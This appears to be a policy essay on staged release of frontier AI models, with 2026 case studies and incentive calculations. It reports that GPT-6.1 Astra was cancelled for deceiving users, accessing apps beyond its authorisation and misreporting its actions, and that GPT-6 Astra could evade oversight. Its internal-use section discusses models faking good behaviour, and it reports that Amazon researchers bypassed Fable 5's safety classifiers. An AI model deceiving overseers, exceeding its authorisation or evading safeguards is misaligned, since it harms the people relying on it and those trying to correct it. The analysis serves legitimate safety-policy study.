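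*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some field evidence by comparing companies that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. Those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. However, the number exploited did not change, and disclosing more flaws lowers the share even if it prevents no attacks. Still, the extra disclosures did not lead to more exploitation, and attackers were already using a smaller share of the flaws at the time of disclosure. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

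Both theoretical models concern time to prepare. The lab in *The Oracle's Gambit* chooses only the length of the head start, so the model doesn't cover whether the lab tested its safeguards. In Gans's model, liability rewards the bank's effort rather than the developer's. A head start could even reduce the developer's reason to be careful. If defenders' repairs halve the harm a faulty filter would cause, they may also halve the damages the developer expects to pay.

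The lab in *The Oracle's Gambit* also counts defenders' losses in full when it chooses the length of the head start. A real company might care less about those losses than about its own sales, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that its choice can fall short of what is best for society. A reviewer could correct this by choosing the length instead.

### Models that stay inside the company

During a head start, the developer can also use the new model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from summer 2026, tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. When the post appeared, the company had used the model internally for four months without releasing it to the public.

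The post is mainly about AI systems that do AI research. A system that a company uses to build its successor can shape the successor's goals. If the first system has goals its developers did not intend, a review before the successor's public release may come too late. The successor may be able to fake good behaviour, and the company may be under great pressure to release it. A long delay also leaves the public and outside researchers with an outdated picture of what AI can do, while only a few people can use the best systems. The author therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

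The post's author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, the benefit that Landolt and colleagues calculate. The two sources reach different conclusions about Mythos largely because they count different harms. The author treats the risk of a catastrophe from models at that level as low, while *The Oracle's Gambit* leaves out what happens inside the lab. The author also takes seriously the drawback that public release helps other companies speed up their own AI research.

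Internal use can also weaken the incentive to be careful. In the incentive constraint, R is what a developer has left after a refusal. Internal use that would happen anyway does not affect the comparison, because the developer has it whether or not it passes the review. But a refusal frees the chips that would have served customers, and the developer can raise R by using them to run the model on its own research. In the worked example, the developer no longer gains from being careful once this extra research is worth more than about $130 million, which becomes more likely as AI gets better at AI research.

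Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies may increasingly limit outside releases for competitive reasons. A company whose AI can do the work of its own researchers can use a small lead to build a larger one. If public release requires an expensive review and internal use requires none, the company has one more reason to keep its best model to itself. Liability could have a similar effect, as noted in the blog post, because internal use rarely harms outsiders directly.

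These are arguments against reviewing only public release. A reviewer could also divide internal use into stages. For example, 20 safety researchers might first test a new model in a sealed environment. After a review, the company's engineers could use it to write code, and after a second review, it could run long experiments with little supervision. Stix and colleagues propose testing for scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals) before internal use begins. They also recommend giving staff different levels of access, and giving selected employees and government agencies a report on the system's abilities and safeguards.

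The law may already allow some oversight of internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release, though a court might read the word more narrowly. They recommend that companies set up internal bodies to oversee internal use. Such a body would know more than an outsider but would have difficulty refusing its own managers. An outside reviewer would have to know that the model exists, and a company can widen internal access overnight by changing a few permissions. The reviewer would need people inside the company or reliable records of how it uses its chips.

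Internal stages could give the developer a strong incentive to take care if the reviewer can enforce them. Suppose internal research with the model is worth $300 million and depends on the same review as the $200 million public stage. Care is then worth $142.5 million to the developer, compared with $57 million when only the public stage depends on the review.

The blog post suggests reversing the usual order: if a model can nearly automate AI research, the company would release it to the public before using it for that research. Outsiders could then discover problems before the model helped to build its successor. But if the model could also help someone make a biological weapon, it would be safer to start with limited internal tests and selected outside testers than with a public release.

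### Once the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, no reviewer can withhold a later stage of that model or recall the copies. The filters and monitoring on the developer's servers are not part of the download, and users can undo much of the model's safety training by training it further. The review before publication therefore has to consider what the model can do without these protections.

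Suppose the earlier system, which brings society $10 million a month if it is safe and costs $40 million a month if it is harmful, is a model that will be useful for two years. One month of use still reveals which it is. If the developer hosts the model, it can withdraw a harmful one after a month, at a cost of $40 million, so release is worthwhile if the reviewer is more than about 14 per cent sure that the model is safe. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm could continue for two years and reach $960 million, so the reviewer needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. In this example, hosting the model for a month before publishing the weights would show whether it is safe, but real harms may take much longer to appear and may depend on changes that only people with the weights can make.

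The hosted stage can also encourage care if the developer wants to publish and expects a real review first. How much it wants to publish may depend on its competitors. In Qi's model, a slower firm may give its weights away to reduce the leader's advantage, even though it earns nothing directly from this. Qi argues informally, without a full proof, that a leader that expects this will release sooner.

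Defenders have to finish preparing before a model is released for download, because attackers can run it afterwards with nobody watching. If a bank needs another month for repairs, a reviewer can extend the defenders' head start on a hosted model, but not on one that anyone can already download.

If thieves copy the weights of a model that a company uses only internally, the effect can be the same as a public release. Outsiders get the model without a review, and defenders may have had no head start. The reviewer should check how well the company protects the weights before it uses such a model widely, even among its own staff.

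## Staged releases of frontier models from 2019 to 2026

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a leading model to a few selected organisations before releasing it, or a version of it, to the public. OpenAI also cancelled one release. To judge what these decisions show about staging, readers need to know who set the stages, what evidence the next stage required, who reviewed that evidence and whether the result of the review changed what happened next.

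Staged releases of frontier models began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019. OpenAI released the smallest of its four versions in February and the larger ones in May, August and November. Between releases, it published samples of the model's output so that people could learn to recognise machine-written text. The company set the schedule, reviewed the results itself and had no fixed test that each larger version had to pass before release.

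### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic first reviewed Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could use it. Early training results suggested such strong abilities that, for the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, according to its *System Card* (2026). The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

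In later tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cyber security work only.

Anthropic's published safety policy did not require this, and the company stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the policy. It assessed the risk of catastrophe from the model as low, but admitted that late in its evaluation it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what its models can do.

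In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model. Willison thought the extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Repairs were slower. Anthropic had separately reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them (14 per cent). The company explained that the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed, that it had probably missed some patches, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

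In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had been repaired and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its account. Anthropic said it withheld them because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. In June the company expanded the programme to 150 partners in 15 countries, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned a broad release within weeks, once it had built enough protections.

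### Fable 5 and the order that shut it off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to approved partners, but adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When the classifiers detect a request about hacking or dangerous biology, an older and weaker model usually answers instead.

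Anthropic's position had changed quickly, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Eighteen days before the launch, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the timing was due to growing confidence in the safeguards.

Anthropic said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. Its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* added that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

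Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

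The concern came from Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards and made Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, including some made by other companies. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

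More than 100 cyber security leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But one official told Politico anonymously that the order was a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

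According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had also promised to address security risks proactively and work with the government on standards for future models. The company offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and the safeguards around them.

### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

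OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages by customer and by use. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyber security, the highest in the company's published safety framework. On 3 September, OpenAI began giving the model to selected organisations, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen that access through its Daybreak programme.

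For most customers, then, the first stage was due to last only days. The limit on hacking help, which addresses the risk that led to the Critical rating, can last much longer. It does less to prevent Astra from evading human oversight, which OpenAI had warned could sometimes happen, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian news report.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but it did badly in the internal tests mentioned earlier. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had missed the company's safety standards.

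OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September and gave no new date. Saachi Jain, who runs its safety systems department, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less inclined to avoid tasks. But it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it first to members of its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets these organisations, lets only approved teams use the model and forbids sharing or reselling access. Google said which customers would get access next but not when.

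About two weeks later, Google extended access to Argon to paying developers and businesses and to subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans, but not to users of its free service. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that Google had continued testing between the two releases, but did not say what result would have stopped the wider one. The order of the later stages looks at least partly commercial, since the next users were all paying customers.

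### The cases compared

| Release | Who set the stages | Evidence the next stage required | Who reviewed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | No fixed test | OpenAI | All four sizes came out |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Strong safeguards, with no published measure | Anthropic, drawing on outside tests | A public version with safeguards after nine weeks |
| Fable 5 after the June order | US government | No published test; Anthropic fixed the bypass and made promises | Commerce Department, after government tests | Public access returned after 19 days |
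| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Safeguards suited to a published risk level | OpenAI | Wider access without advanced help with hacking |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | An internal standard for honesty and staying within limits | OpenAI | OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | None stated publicly | Google | Access for paying customers after two weeks |

In five of the six rows, the developer set the stages and made the final decision. Outsiders tested some of the models but could not block the next stage. In the clearest case of a developer refusing to proceed, OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results.

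The government imposed stages only on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although its request had also shaped the release of GPT-5.6. Its order shows that a reviewer can withdraw a system from people who already use it. Anthropic said it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people. But most had used it for only three days and could go back to an older Claude model, so withdrawal did far less damage than it would have after a year. The government also lifted the order within three weeks.

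Since then, it has become harder to distinguish chosen stages from imposed ones. A developer that has watched a rival lose two models may start with a small group of users to avoid the same outcome. Google's first users included governments, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still off the market. Outsiders can see that a company announced a restricted release, but they cannot easily tell how much it feared an order.

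### Criteria published before the decision

A developer can work towards the next stage only if it knows roughly what the reviewer will require. Among the 2026 cases, GPT-6 Astra comes closest to meeting this condition, because OpenAI published its risk levels before rating the model. But OpenAI itself decided which level the model had reached and whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic announced its condition for a wider release two months in advance but did not say how strong the safeguards had to be, so the change between 22 May and 9 June is hard to judge. The new safeguards may have become ready in those 18 days, or the company may have accepted a weaker standard than it had in mind in May. Outsiders could have told which happened if Anthropic had set a target, such as a maximum success rate for skilled attackers.

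Five months before Argon, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out a process for identifying dangerous levels of ability. That process could have supplied a public test for moving from Fairwind partners to paying customers, but the coverage of Argon's release mentions no such test. OpenAI did not explain the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed until after it cancelled the model.

The government's criteria for Fable 5 were the least clear because it never published them, even when it lifted the order. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the Commerce Department state which abilities trigger a review, how serious a fault must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Under this proposal, an emergency order would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

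Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, that technique would score very low on what it adds to existing tools. Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which such a score would have helped it, so a regulator should test the scale on other cases before relying on it. But even an imperfect scale would help developers judge which faults could make them lose a stage.

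### Has anyone lost a stage through carelessness?

None of these cases provides the clearest evidence for the incentive, which would be a developer losing a stage because it had taken too little care, and others then taking more care to avoid the same loss.

Fable 5 comes closest. Anthropic lost access to its market after outsiders got past its safeguards, and more testing might have found their technique first. The company blocked the technique less than three weeks after learning of it, so the fault was not especially hard to repair. But Anthropic had also worked on the safeguards for months and invited outsiders to attack them, which is hard to reconcile with neglect. It reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government published no finding that would settle the matter.

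Developers could also learn from the official's complaint that they should answer quickly when the White House calls. That lesson could help in an emergency, but it gives a company no reason to test its model more thoroughly before launch.

An order that strikes careful and careless developers alike weakens the incentive to be careful. In the first worked example, care was worth $57 million. Suppose every developer that passes also has a 20 per cent chance of losing the next stage for reasons unrelated to its care. Care is then worth

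(0.9 − 0.6) × 0.8 × 0.95 × $200 million = $45.6 million.

This still exceeds the $20 million cost, but the extra risk has cost the developer money and made care less rewarding.

The order did lead to safety work. Anthropic trained the new classifier while its models were off the market, which it might not have done so quickly otherwise. But most of that work concerned one reported technique, which by Anthropic's account posed little danger. If a government restores access once a company fixes a reported fault, the company will fix that fault but may do little extra searching for unreported ones.

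To avoid discouraging disclosure, the Atlantic Council article recommends that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's behaviour rather than OpenAI's safety effort. OpenAI has not said that anyone skipped a test or cut the safety work short. It also lost less than the full value of a new flagship by cancelling the model, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

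The doubling of Anthropic's safeguards team is better evidence of an incentive. The company had made strong safeguards a condition of the next stage, which it wanted to reach, and it moved staff to the work, as the theory predicts. But the figure comes from Anthropic's own post defending its conduct, and the company had other reasons to want good safeguards. A public model that helped criminals break into banks would have been a disaster for it under any release plan.

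### When each release is a small advance

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, doubted that staged release mattered much for models that people use through a developer's service. He argued that new models rarely went far beyond existing ones, so releasing them gradually would achieve little. He also thought staging would be unnecessary for a company that tested its models well, left a margin for error, resisted attacks on its safeguards and monitored use. He did not believe any company yet did all of this very well.

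Despite his doubts, he thought staging would matter more once fairly small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. For that situation, he tentatively suggested withholding further training and powerful add-on tools at first, or giving fuller access only to trusted users.

Mythos Preview fits the exception. Anthropic described it as a larger jump than most earlier releases. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous leading model. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Giving such a model to defenders first had an obvious purpose, though their nine-week head start was much shorter than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated.

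Argon is harder to classify. It matched GPT-6 Astra on a general index of ability, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, so the public could already buy a model about as capable overall. But the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. If Argon had answered them, its release would have given attackers something new despite the equal scores. The size of an advance should therefore be measured by what an untrusted user can do with the model with any safeguards in place, and a general score is a poor measure of that.

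The Fable 5 launch also tests the claim that good preparation makes staging unnecessary. Thousands of hours of attacks did not reveal the technique that Amazon reported within days of the launch. Project Glasswing was unlikely to reveal it either, because the partners had permission to do the work that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block. Anthropic learned a lot about the model from the first stage, but much less about those classifiers. Giving the finished public version to a few thousand ordinary customers for a few weeks would have been a better trial.

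Stein-Perlman was writing about misuse and about finding faults before everyone has access. Small advances also affect the incentive, for a different reason. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million and the old one would still earn $170 million if the reviewer refused the new one. With the same chances of passing, care is worth only

(0.9 − 0.6) × 0.95 × ($200 million − $170 million) = $8.55 million

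to the developer, less than half its cost. The threat of refusal is much stronger when the new model is far better than the old one.

His doubt was reasonable for most hosted models in 2024 and still is for minor updates, but it applies poorly to Mythos Preview and never applied well to published weights. GPT-2 is the only case here in which the developer released weights, and it was far weaker than the others.

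### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done with Mythos Preview if a restricted release had been impossible. It might have kept the model to itself, or built the safeguards sooner and released it to everyone in May. These choices would have led to different amounts of safety work, and we can't infer either amount from the actual release.

Comparing staged models with other models does not show how staging affects developers' safety effort. Companies stage the releases that worry them most, and they also test those models most heavily. If staged models had received twice as much testing, their danger could explain both the testing and the staging. More accidents among staged models would not show that staging had made developers careless, because those models may have been more dangerous to begin with.

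Other pressures changed at the same time. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, eight days before it released Fable 5, and was suing the Pentagon over being labelled a supply-chain risk. An accident that month would have done the company unusual harm, whatever its release plan. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its annual developer conference, when bad behaviour by a model would have attracted a lot of attention.

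The fact that no developer has been punished also does not show whether the threat of refusal works. No developer would be refused a stage for carelessness if the threat made them all take care, but the public record might look the same if the threat did nothing and reviewers could not see effort. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need records of a company's safety work from before and after it learned that its next stage depended on a review.

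A government programme could provide a better comparison. If officials reviewed every model above a threshold of ability and none below it, researchers could compare the safety work on models just above and just below the threshold. The executive order of 2 June sets up a voluntary version of such a programme. But it uses classified tests to define which models it covers, so outsiders cannot tell which models were close to the threshold.
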